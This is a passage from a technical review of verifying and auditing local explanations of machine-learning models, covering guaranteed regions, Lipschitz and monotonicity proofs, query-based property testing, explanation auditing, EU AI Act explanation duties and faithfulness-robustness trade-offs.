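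For another patient, the same model produced the misleading plot mentioned earlier, where the SHAP values rise with age but the predicted risk would fall. The dotted lines were far apart, a sign that the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. A card for a forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth showed the same problem. Günther and colleagues don't claim that a card can make every explanation usable, and some cards only show the receiver that the usual interpretation is invalid.

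Günther and colleagues leave testing the cards on users to future work. They cite a 2024 study in which laypeople found counterfactuals easier to understand when these covered a region. But a loan applicant can check a list of conditions more easily than a doctor can interpret a plot with dotted lines, and the researchers acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical.

### Proving that a region has no exceptions

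The two cards come with different kinds of guarantee. For the loan card, the software reads the region off the tree. The counterfactual falls into one leaf, and the questions on the path to that leaf define a box in which every possible applicant is guaranteed to get the same output. The true region may be larger, since neighbouring leaves can have the same label. On the heart-disease card, the dotted lines depend only on patients in the data, so another patient in the same box could fall outside them.

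Proving a guarantee means showing that no input in the region has a different label. For a single tree, the software checks whether any leaf with the other label overlaps the region. It can find a strong counterfactual just as easily, by measuring the distance from x0 to each leaf with the other label and taking the nearest.

Forests are much harder to check because the prediction depends on the votes of all the trees. The direct method takes each combination of one leaf per tree, checks whether some input in the region reaches all of those leaves, and if so counts the votes. If each of k trees has m leaves, there are up to m^k combinations. Three trees with eight leaves each have up to 512, and the 100 trees of the heart-disease model have up to 8^100, or about 2 × 10^90.

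Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study how far better methods can help. The table lists their results, and earlier ones they cite, for two tasks. The first is to check whether fixing a given set of features guarantees the label, whatever values the other features take. The second is to find the smallest set that guarantees it.

| Model | Check a given set | Find the smallest set |
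|---|---|---|
| One linear model | fast | fast |
| One decision tree | fast | NP-hard |
| A fixed number of trees | fast | NP-hard |
| Any number of trees | coNP-complete | harder still |
| Two linear models | coNP-complete | harder still with five |
| A neural network | coNP-complete | harder still |

When a check is coNP-complete, software can quickly confirm an exception once it is found, but no known method can quickly prove for every model that there are none. "Fast" for a fixed number of trees means the time grows as a power of the trees' size, with an exponent that probably has to grow with the number of trees. Using smaller trees doesn't remove the difficulty if there are many of them, so Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when a developer wants explanations with guarantees.

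The result for two linear models seems surprising because each model is easy to explain by itself. Suppose a bank approves an application only if both models do. The first requires the items on a list to total at least 100 points, and the second at most 100, so the bank approves exactly those applications whose items total 100. Deciding whether any selection from a long list of numbers has a given sum is a well-known hard problem.

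Developers who don't need the smallest set can start with all the features fixed, free them one at a time, and keep each one free if the guarantee still holds. This takes one check per feature, and for monotone models each check takes only two runs. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) confirm that finding a set with no superfluous feature is quick for a single tree. They prove that it is hard for decision sets, which are unordered lists of if-then rules, even though every rule can be short. A model that is easy to read can therefore still be hard to explain with a guarantee.

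These results describe the worst case. Researchers translate tree ensembles into logical formulas or optimisation problems and give them to general-purpose solvers, which may still succeed on a particular model. If a solver proves that a region has no exceptions, the guarantee is as strong as one read off a single tree.

### Accepting some exceptions

A strict guarantee can require fixing almost every feature, because a single unusual combination of feature values can break it. Many researchers therefore ask only that the label stay the same with probability δ. This can make explanations shorter, but it doesn't make them easier to find. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, discussed earlier, proves that finding a minimal set of this kind is hard even for one tree. *Unifying Formal Explanations* extends the result to neural networks and tree ensembles when a fixed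 dataset supplies the values of the free features. It also proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest, even if the dataset contains only one record.

The paper finds that explaining the model as a whole is easier. The goal is then to find features that, when fixed, preserve the label with probability δ on average over all inputs. For one applicant, fixing another feature can lower this probability, because it may place the applicant in a group where most people get the other label, but fixing more features never lowers the average over everyone. Removing features one at a time therefore works, and it is efficient if the dataset is fixed and the model runs efficiently.

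We can infer little about a particular applicant from the average. If the probability is 1 for 90 per cent of people and 0.5 for the other 10 per cent, the average is 0.95, but the listed features leave the decision as uncertain as a coin toss for someone in the second group.

### Estimating a region by sampling

Without access to the inside of a model, a developer can test a region by running the model on random inputs from it. If a share p of the region consists of exceptions, the chance that Q random points all miss them is

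(1 − p)^Q ≤ e^(−pQ).

With 1,000 points, the chance of missing every exception is below 0.005 per cent if exceptions make up 1 per cent of the region, but 37 per cent if they make up 0.1 per cent. If all 1,000 points get the same label, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.3 per cent.

Sampling therefore produces an imperfect anchor with an upper bound on the share of exceptions. Like other imperfect anchors, it is uninformative over trees of unlimited depth, but an auditor can still use the bound.

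*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) applies sampling to explanations that predict the model's score, such as LIME's linear approximations. It defines fidelity at a point as 1 minus the difference between the explanation's prediction and the model's output, and looks for the largest cube around x0 in which fidelity never falls below a threshold. The algorithm tests up to Q points in a cube. If all pass, it tries a larger cube. If one fails, it tries a size between that cube and the last one that passed.

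It can spread the points evenly, draw them in clusters around random centres, or concentrate on the clusters where fidelity is lowest. Spreading them evenly was enough for up to about 100 features, and concentrating on the lowest-fidelity clusters worked best for around 10,000.

If Q points are spread evenly over the tested region, the chance that the lowest fidelity found is more than ε above the true minimum is at most e^(−QF), where F is the share of the region with a fidelity within ε of that minimum. F is unknown, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the same points. This is a weakness, because the estimate may not reflect a small pocket of low fidelity that every point missed. F is also a share of the region's volume, which can differ greatly from the share of real people who fall in the low-fidelity part of the region.

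In an artificial test with ten features, the correct half-width of the cube was 0.1. With ten points per cube, the third method gave 0.142 on average, so it certified regions that contained violations. With 10,000 points, two methods gave 0.1 and the clustered one gave 0.117. On a credit dataset with 23 features, the developers could reuse each explanation throughout its region, so covering the whole dataset took about a tenth as many explanations and less than 20 per cent as many model runs as LIME would have needed.

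Later work by Jin, Xue and colleagues on probabilistic stability also relies on sampling. It estimates how often the label stays the same after revealing a few extra features chosen at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random trials are enough to estimate this frequency to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of features.

### Turning samples into a proof

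If a model's Lipschitz constant L is known, testing a point can also establish the label of nearby untested inputs. Suppose L = 2 and every tested point scores more than 0.2 above the threshold. The label then cannot change within a distance of 0.1 of any tested point. With two features between 0 and 1, a grid of 64 points covers every input and proves that the label never changes, but with ten such features the grid needs about 10^12 points.

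Dhurandhar and colleagues also use L to certify a small region without testing any points. If a linear explanation with weights α matches the model at x0, its error stays below a tolerance τ within a distance of

τ / (‖α‖ + L).

With a tolerance of 0.1 and both ‖α‖ and L equal to 1, the guaranteed distance is 0.05. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the explanation and the model move in opposite directions. If the smoothness constant is 1, a gradient explanation has the same guarantee up to a distance of about 0.45, because its slope matches the model's at x0.

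### When the region is too small to matter

A guaranteed region can be correct and still useless. The ball of radius 0.2 with ten features covers only one applicant in four million, yet it lowers the complexity from 1 to 0.99999975, so the explanation counts as informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual may be stable only under tiny changes. They answer that the card shows the size of the region, so the applicant can see that it is too small. This prevents a false conclusion but doesn't give the applicant a more useful explanation.

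Using a shape other than a cube sometimes lets the region cover more inputs. In the artificial test with ten features, the model near x0 is the sum of the features, and the explanation predicts three quarters of that sum. The explanation is accurate enough wherever the sum is between −1 and 1, which is true for about a fifth of the inputs with features between −2 and 2. The largest cube in which it is always accurate enough covers only about one in ten trillion of those inputs, because the explanation must be accurate enough even in the corners where all ten features are high or all are low.

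Boxes that leave some features free can be much larger. The German loan card puts no limit on housing, other loans or how far savings can rise. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, a randomly chosen applicant's leaf covers, on average, at least one applicant in 1,024. A forest has no such minimum. The 100 trees of the heart-disease model can make up to 700 cuts, enough to divide ten features into as many as 3 × 10^18 cells. Many neighbouring cells may share a label, but proving this for a large region requires the hard check described above.

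As with the ball around a counterfactual, a region large enough for the 32-year-old may be far too small for an auditor, who needs large regions around most applicants. Günther and colleagues conjecture in their first paper that only a simple model can have useful local explanations at every point. If so, adding regions to the explanations of a complicated bank model can help particular applicants, but it cannot give the auditor a complete picture of the model.

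## Checking that the assumption holds

A receiver who wrongly believes that a model is monotone can draw false conclusions from a true counterfactual. The belief is justified if the developer constrained the model to be monotone, or if someone with access to the weights proved that it is. Someone who can only run the model can search for violations, but finding none gives weaker support. The same three approaches can support an assumption about a Lipschitz constant or a limit on the number of features.

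Properties that come from the design are the easiest to check. For the basic monotone networks that *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* describes, an inspector only has to confirm that no weight is negative and that the functions between the layers never decrease. For a network with orthogonal layers, the inspector can confirm that L is at most 1 with one matrix multiplication per layer. Anyone who can see a decision tree can read off its depth and the features it uses. The applicant still has to trust that the bank runs the model the inspector saw.

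### Proving a Lipschitz constant

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is made up of linear pieces, each with its own set of active units, and L is the slope of the steepest piece. A network with ten features and one hidden layer of 100 units can have about 19 trillion pieces. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes several ways to compute L exactly, all of which take exponential time.

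The cheapest alternative is to multiply the layers' constants, which, as mentioned earlier, usually gives a bound that is far too high. Take the network

f(x) = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0),

which computes the absolute value of x. Its L is 1, but each of its two matrices can stretch an input by √2, so the product is 2. Ten copies in a row still compute the absolute value, and the product rises to 1,024. A bank that relied on this figure would guarantee a ball around a counterfactual 1,024 times narrower than the true L allows.

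LipSDP, a method from 2019 that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews, finds tighter bounds. It uses the fact that a unit's output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more. If the input changes by v and the output by y, then y(v − y) ≥ 0. In the example, let x change by Δ and the outputs of the two units by y1 and y2. Then

Δ² − (y1 + y2)² = (Δ − y1 + y2)² + 2·y1(Δ − y1) + 2·y2(−Δ − y2).

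No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than x does, and L is at most 1. LipSDP searches for such proofs automatically. It gives each unit a non-negative multiplier, here 2, and looks for the smallest t for which the squared change in the output is at most t times the squared change in the input. L is then at most √t. For the ten copies in a row, LipSDP also finds the exact value of 1.

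LipSDP's bound can still be as loose as the product. If we subtract the second unit instead of adding it, the network computes x, but the bound is 2. The method doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never active at the same input.

LipSDP also needs a lot of memory, because its matrix has a row and a column for every input and hidden unit. For a million hidden units, the full matrix would have 10¹² entries and take about eight terabytes. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews faster versions for deep networks. ECLipsE constructs a valid but not necessarily optimal solution, and in experiments its bounds were nearly as tight as LipSDP's. EP-LipSDP turns the task into an eigenvalue problem and keeps the optimal bound. For very large networks, it is more practical to design the network to have a known L. The LipNeXt networks,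 with up to two billion parameters, are built to have L = 1.

An auditor who has the weights and the multipliers can check that one matrix has no positive eigenvalue, without repeating the search. Because ReLU networks have kinks, the resulting L makes their counterfactuals informative but not their gradients.

### Proving monotonicity

A ReLU network is monotone if none of its linear pieces slopes downwards in any feature. For example,

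f(x) = 2·max(x, 0) − max(x − 1, 0)

has slopes of 0, 2 and 1, so it is monotone despite its negative weight. A cheap check might treat each unit as if it could be active or inactive regardless of the other. It would then consider the case in which only the second unit is active, get a slope of −1 and fail to confirm that the network is monotone. An exact check has to establish that this case never occurs.

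*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies the exact monotonicity check for ReLU networks as coNP-complete. As with exceptions in a guaranteed region, a violation is quick to confirm once found, but proving that there are none can be hard. The hardness proof in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) again encodes a logical formula in a network that is monotone only if the formula has no solution.

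Checking monotonicity is no harder in this sense than proving that a network's output stays within a given interval, and Wurm notes that existing software for proving such bounds can handle monotonicity without modification. One way is to combine two copies of the network, require the second copy's input to be at least as high as the first's on every feature, and check whether the second copy's output can ever be lower.

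These are worst-case results, but Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that slight random changes to every weight do not make exact verification of ReLU networks fast on average, unless a widely held assumption about computing is false. This suggests that the hard networks are not just rare exceptions that a small change in the weights would remove. A particular bank's network may still be easy to verify.

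A proof also covers only one set of weights, so a bank that retrains its model every month needs a new proof every month. Proving a property for a range of weights is harder. Wurm shows that if each weight can vary within even a tiny interval, verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Because uncertain weights in successive layers multiply each other, this is true even of networks without ReLU units, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

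### Testing a property by queries

An outsider who can only run the model can disprove a claimed Lipschitz constant L but can't confirm it. L must be at least the difference between any two outputs divided by the distance between their inputs. The noisy line x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has an L of 11. But if the outsider chooses inputs spaced at multiples of 2π/1000 (about 0.0063), the outputs all lie on a straight line with slope 1, so they only show that L is at least 1.

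Property testing is easier than deciding exactly whether a function has a property. The tester must accept functions that have the property and reject functions that are ε-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. A function is ε-far from the property if at least a fraction ε of its outputs would have to change for it to have the property. For functions in between, either answer is acceptable.

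Suppose a model labels applicants from 20 yes-or-no features, which allow about a million combinations. A simple test for monotonicity picks a random pair of combinations that differ in one answer and checks that the label doesn't fall when that answer changes from "no" to "yes". If a model with d features is ε-far from monotone, at least a share ε/d of these pairs violate monotonicity. With ε = 0.01, that is at least one pair in 2,000, so 6,000 random pairs reveal a violation with 95 per cent probability. This takes 12,000 runs of the model.

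With many features, better tests need only about √d queries for a fixed ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries*, prove that no test can do much better, even if each query can depend on earlier answers.

Chen and colleagues' proof builds on an earlier construction that divides the inputs into a very large number of groups. An input belongs to a particular group only if about √d specific features are all "yes", and within each group a single secret feature decides the label. A "yes" on that feature leads to approval in one family of models, which are monotone, and to rejection in the other. To tell the families apart, the tester must find two inputs in the same group that differ in the secret feature. But changing many more than √d features at once usually produces an input outside the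 group, so each query can check only about √d of the d candidates. In this simple version, the tester can use a shortcut that needs only about d^(1/4) queries. Chen and colleagues prevent this by dividing the groups again over many levels.

Chakrabarty and Seshadhri showed in 2013 that about d/ε queries are enough to test whether a score, rather than a label, is monotone in d yes-or-no features. The same number is enough to test whether changing one feature ever moves the score by more than L. For a fixed ε, this is close to the fewest queries possible for both tests.

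Testing whether a label depends on at most k features can take far fewer queries. Blais's 2009 method needs on the order of k log k + k/ε queries, regardless of the total number of features. It divides the features into random groups and compares inputs that differ in some of the groups. Whenever the label changes, it uses binary search to find a group that affects the label. If it finds more than k such groups, the model uses more than k features. The test doesn't identify the features themselves.

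### What a passed test leaves open

With 20 features and ε = 0.01, a model can violate monotonicity on up to about 10,000 combinations without being ε-far from monotone. The definition counts every combination equally, whether or not any applicant has it. If the bank has 10,000 applicants, the model could violate monotonicity for every one of them and still be close enough to monotone to pass.

A model that approves very few combinations is always close to monotone, because it is close to a model that rejects everyone, which is monotone. A newer variant, relative-error testing, therefore compares the number of outputs that would have to change to make the model monotone with N, the number of approved combinations. According to Chen and colleagues, about log N queries are enough for this variant, and nearly that many are necessary.

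Passing the test also does little to make a counterfactual informative. Suppose a bank approves applicants with exactly the values in the counterfactual xC and rejects everyone else. If the features are continuous, random queries will never hit xC, so the test can't distinguish this model from one that rejects everyone, which is monotone. The model passes and the counterfactual is true, but nobody with higher values than xC gets the loan. More generally, a receiver who knows only that the model is close to monotone must allow for exceptions around any finite set of sample points, so the complexity is the same with and without the counterfactual. An applicant would learn more from random queries in the region above xC, which at least put a bound on the share of rejections there.

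### Auditing explanations without choosing the inputs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study an auditor with even less access. The auditor receives data on randomly drawn people, along with the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each, but cannot run the model on other inputs. Rejected applicants who pool their letters would be in this position.

Each explanation has a region around the person and a simple rule that is supposed to predict the model's decisions there. For an anchor, the region is a box and the rule gives everyone in it the same label, while for a gradient, the region is a ball and the rule divides it with a straight boundary. An explanation is bad if its rule is wrong for at least a share γ of the people in the region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations that are bad.

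The difficulty depends mainly on the locality λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. To check an explanation, the auditor needs data on other people in its region, and on average only one person in 1/λ falls into the smallest one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that uses half of the data to check the explanations in the other half. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, it needs

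1/ε2² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε1²)

people, where ε2 is the permitted error in the estimated share and ε1 is a relative tolerance on the threshold γ. If every region contains at least 5 per cent of the population, γ and ε1 are both 0.1, and ε2 is 0.05, this is on the order of 200,000 people.

Their lower bound shows that small regions are a problem for every method. For any sufficiently small λ, there are a model and a set of explanations for which an auditor with data on at most

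1/(2592 · λ^(1 − 8ε))

people gets the share wrong with a probability of at least 1/3, where ε is the larger of the two tolerances. One might hope to combine rough estimates from many regions, each containing only a few people. The proof rules this out with two kinds of model that have different shares of bad explanations but look exactly the same until the auditor has seen enough people in a single region.

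Regions can become extremely small when there are many features. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle one a different label from the other two. Suppose an explanation for a person on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a straight boundary. Then either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most a share 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. This share is less than one in a billion for 20 features and about one in 2 × 10²³ for 50. The lower bound is for boxes rather than balls, but it shows that for boxes this small and a tolerance of 0.01, even data on 10¹⁸ people can be too little.

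The example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors for tables with few features can be useful and auditable. But they conclude that auditors of complicated models need more access. An auditor who can choose the inputs can sample inside a stated region, however small, though many of those inputs may not resemble any real person. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP values, which come with neither a region nor a rule.

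### When the provider benefits from a harmless explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial situations. A company that builds a diagnostic tool with doctors wants its explanations to be as helpful as possible. A bank that rejects a customer has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest, because the customer may use it to challenge the decision.

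The bank can achieve this without lying. Different explanation methods and settings can give different results for the same decision, and Bordt and colleagues argue that a provider can choose among them without anyone noticing. The bank that records income twice can likewise decide which record gets the SHAP attribution. Tests can at best show that an explanation is consistent with the decisions, and Bordt and colleagues argue that examiners would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

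If an explanation is uninformative, even the test of consistency can't prove it false using the decisions that a random group of applicants gets. Whatever those decisions are, some plausible model with the same explanation fits them.

Two cases can be enough to refute a declared property. Suppose a bank declares that its model is monotone in income. If two applicants differ only in income, and the bank approves the poorer one and rejects the richer one, the declaration is false. If the bank declares that the model uses only five features, two applicants who match on those five but get different decisions would refute it. The declaration also applies to every applicant, so the bank can't adapt it to whoever is complaining.

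Applicants who only pool their letters may still not find such a pair. Two applicants are comparable if one is at least as high as the other on every feature. For a model that is monotone in ten independent continuous features, two random applicants are comparable with probability 1/512, so a thousand applicants form about 976 comparable pairs out of 499,500. With 20 features, they form only about one. An inspector who has the weights, or is at least allowed to run the model on chosen inputs, can check the declaration much more thoroughly.

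Bordt and colleagues also conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the provider discretion should forbid black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

### What EU law requires

Two articles of the AI Act are relevant. Article 13 covers a provider's duties to the deployer of a high-risk system, such as a bank that uses another company's credit-scoring system. According to the *Article 13* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and the instructions for use must include, where applicable, information that helps them do so. A declared Lipschitz constant or a list of monotone features would fit in these instructions, but the article doesn't require either.

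Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for credit scoring, except systems listed there for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

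The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 13, systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, systems in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 was not postponed, so the Act's general date applies to it. It is unclear how useful the right will be before December 2027, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk have been postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A rejected applicant may have more success with the EU's data protection law. Günther and colleagues cite a 2025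 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet*, on the duty to explain fully automated decisions.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 names an explanation method, requires a guaranteed region, or states that an ordinary list of SHAP values would be insufficient. Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help providers comply with Article 13 and give deployers material for the explanations that Article 86 requires. They do not claim that explanations without these cards would break the law. Bordt and colleagues go further and consider post-hoc explanations unsuitable for achieving the law's aims in adversarial situations, but they were writing about a draft of the Act that, on their reading, created no general duty to explain decisions.

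Technical standards being developed by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC may settle part of the question. Once the EU publishes references to these standards, authorities will presume that a provider who follows them complies with the requirements they cover.

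## What the assumptions cost in faithfulness

A developer whose model fails these checks can rebuild the model so that the assumption is true, keep the model and compute its explanations as if the assumption were true, or declare anyway that the model has the property.

Rebuilding the model does not reduce faithfulness, because the explanation describes the model that makes the decisions. It can reduce accuracy, by eight percentage points for the constrained ImageNet network discussed earlier and typically by less than 0.2 per cent for monotone credit models on large datasets. Chen et al. (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, trained networks to make it harder for an attacker to change which features rank as most important, and report that the networks retained their accuracy.

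If the developer changes only the explanation, the model stays just as accurate, but the explanation may describe a different function from the one the model computes. LIME, for example, fits a straight line to a model that may be curved.

A false declaration does the most damage to faithfulness. Suppose a developer declares that the noisy line, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), is exactly straight, and correctly discloses its output and gradient at 0, which are 0 and 11. The receiver concludes that the model is 11x, which is wrong at every input except 0. The explanation still counts as informative because it reduces the plausible models to a single line, even though the declaration had already excluded the true model. Running the model at one more input, such as x = 0.5, would expose the mistake.

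### Two slopes for the same point

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the input, SmoothGrad's average gradient for the noisy line at 0 is

1 + 10 · e^(−(1000σ)²/2).

With σ = 0.01, the second term is about 2 × 10⁻²¹, so SmoothGrad returns a slope of 1, although the true slope is 11.

The average gradient is also the exact gradient of a second model, which averages f's outputs over the same noise. Here that model is practically the line y = x. A slope of 1 is perfectly faithful if a bank makes its decisions with the averaged model, as in randomized smoothing. If the bank uses f instead, 1 is the slope of a function it doesn't use, although that function never differs from f by more than 0.01.

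Which slope predicts f better depends on how far the input moves from 0.

| Change in x | Actual change in output | Predicted with slope 11 | Predicted with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0094 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Slope 11 is better for changes up to about 0.0019, and slope 1 is better for all larger ones.

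Smoothing can also make an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues proved that the exact gradient is uninformative for models that are only known to stay close to a line. The gradient averaged over inputs x0 + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, equals the average of f(x0 + σZ) · Z / σ. If the model stays within 0.01 of some line, its deviations from the line can shift this average by at most 0.8 × 0.01/σ. With σ = 0.1, the line's slope is therefore within 0.08 of the average gradient. Someone who knows that f(0) = 0 and gets an average gradient of 1 can conclude that f(0.5) lies between 0.44 and 0.56. With σ = 0.01, the slope could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8, so σ has to be large compared with the deviations.

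### Measuring infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a measure that requires the user to choose which changes matter. The infidelity of an explanation Φ is

E[ ( I · Φ − ( f(x0) − f(x0 − I) ) )² ],

where I is a random change to the input. It is the average squared error when someone uses the explanation to predict how the output responds to such changes.

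The method with the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of I. If I changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount, it is the gradient. If I blanks out random sets of features with suitable probabilities, it is SHAP, with each SHAP value divided by its feature's value. If I makes Gaussian changes with standard deviation σ, it is the SmoothGrad average with the same σ. On the noisy line, the most faithful slope at 0 is therefore 10.95 for σ = 0.0001, 7.1 for σ = 0.001 and 1 for σ = 0.01.

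A second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most r. For the noisy line at 0 with r = 0.01, it is 20 for the exact gradient and practically zero for the smoothed gradient. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity is worthless by itself, since an explanation that is the same for every input has zero sensitivity.

They tested whether smoothing can improve both measures, using 50 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives their results when the perturbation I blanks out random squares of the image. The gradients are multiplied by the pixel values.

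| Images | Infidelity, plain gradient | Infidelity, SmoothGrad | Sensitivity, plain gradient | Sensitivity, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.99 | 13.94 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.59 |

Smoothing never made sensitivity or infidelity worse, although it barely improved infidelity on ImageNet. When Yeh and colleagues gradually widened the noise on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

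They also prove that smoothing lowers infidelity, provided that the explanation varies much more from point to point than the model's response to input changes does, and that the explanation's errors at neighbouring points largely cancel. The noisy line meets both conditions for changes of about 0.1, because its slope varies widely while its output stays close to a straight line. A model with a steady gradient has no such errors to cancel, so smoothing helps little.

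Lower infidelity did not always help people. Yeh and colleagues trained one network to tell birds from frogs by the picture and another by the caption. They then asked 16 people to judge from explanations whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
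| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Explanation with the lowest infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

SmoothGrad reduced infidelity by almost a third, but people still did no better than chance. For the last explanation, the researchers chose a perturbation I that removes either the picture or the caption, which is the comparison people needed. Each percentage comes from only 32 answers, but 88 per cent is far above the rest.

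### Why other studies find a cost

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's. A robust model therefore has robust explanations without smoothing. For other models, smoothing makes explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

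Yeh and colleagues' results fit the claim about robust models. For an MNIST network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, the plain gradient had a sensitivity of 0.21 and an infidelity of 0.36, compared with 2.32 and 2.42 for an ordinary network. Part of the lower infidelity may only reflect smaller changes in the robust network's scores, because infidelity depends on their scale.

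The two papers seem to conflict about other models, but they can both be right if they measure faithfulness differently. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* that under certain settings Tan and Tian's measure amounts to gradient matching, the squared distance between the explanation and the exact gradient. The exact gradient is perfect on this measure by definition, so smoothing can only make the explanation worse. For the noisy line, a slope of 1 differs from the exact gradient by 10 at x = 0 and by about 7 at a typical input.

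Smoothing can make explanations less faithful without making them more robust. Tadesse and colleagues measure robustness by how much explanations differ between all pairs of inputs in a test set. For f(x) = x³, the gradient is 3x² and SmoothGrad returns 3x² + 3σ². The added term is the same for every input, so the explanations become less faithful but the differences between them don't change. For f(x) = eˣ, SmoothGrad multiplies every gradient by e^(σ²/2), which is 1.65 for σ = 1. This increases the differences, so the explanations become less robust as well as less faithful.

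Tadesse and colleagues instead let the user set a weight for each property and compute the explanations that minimise the weighted total. With gradient matching and their measure of robustness, the best explanations are the model's gradients, each moved the same fraction of the way towards the average gradient. For x³ between −5 and 5, the average gradient is 25. If the explanations move halfway towards it, the slope at x = 0 is 12.5 instead of 0, and at x = 5 it is 50 instead of 75. The two properties conflict unless the model is a straight line, which has a constant gradient.

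How much weight to give faithfulness and robustness depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people auditing a model for compliance did better with faithful explanations, while people predicting what a model would do in new cases did better with robust ones. This fits the example of the noisy line, where a slope of 1 predicts distant outputs well but leaves out the wiggles an auditor would need to see.

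Other test results also depend on the measure used. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) examines MeTFA, which smooths explanations by sampling and a statistical test. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations by traditional measures but raised it considerably by the paper's own "robust" measures. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, find that methods such as Grad-CAM introduce distortion when they smooth an explanation by replacing the model with a surrogate. The paper measures this distortion as an "explanation gap". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes the more optimistic view that robust explanations should generally help to uncover faithful ones, but acknowledges that their stability can vary with the measure of faithfulness.

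*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and have to rely on substitutes. They also need to know whom the explanation is for. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) compare a loan applicant with a scientist. The applicant needs a list with no irrelevant features, because acting on a listed feature should change the decision. The scientist can discard irrelevant features but may miss a discovery if the list omits a relevant one.

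*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a measure of faithfulness has to specify which cases to compare, how to assess them and how to combine the results. Its example is a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons a lender gives to rejected applicants. The paper argues that those three specifications should depend partly on the disclosure rules and the purpose of the disclosure, so mathematics alone can't determine the right measure.

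### What simple explanations cannot match

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, which treats local explanations as approximations of the model, also proves a "no free lunch" theorem. Let G be the set of simple functions allowed as explanations, such as all straight lines, and let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any function in G can achieve when approximating the model f. Then however well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood of the input x0 being explained, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G).

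For f(x) = |x| between −1 and 1, with x0 = 0.5, the line y = x fits perfectly for every positive input but is off by 2 at x = −1. The best single line, y = 0.5, is off by at most 0.5, so d(f, G) is 0.5. In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the straight path from x0 to the input where the explanation's error is largest.

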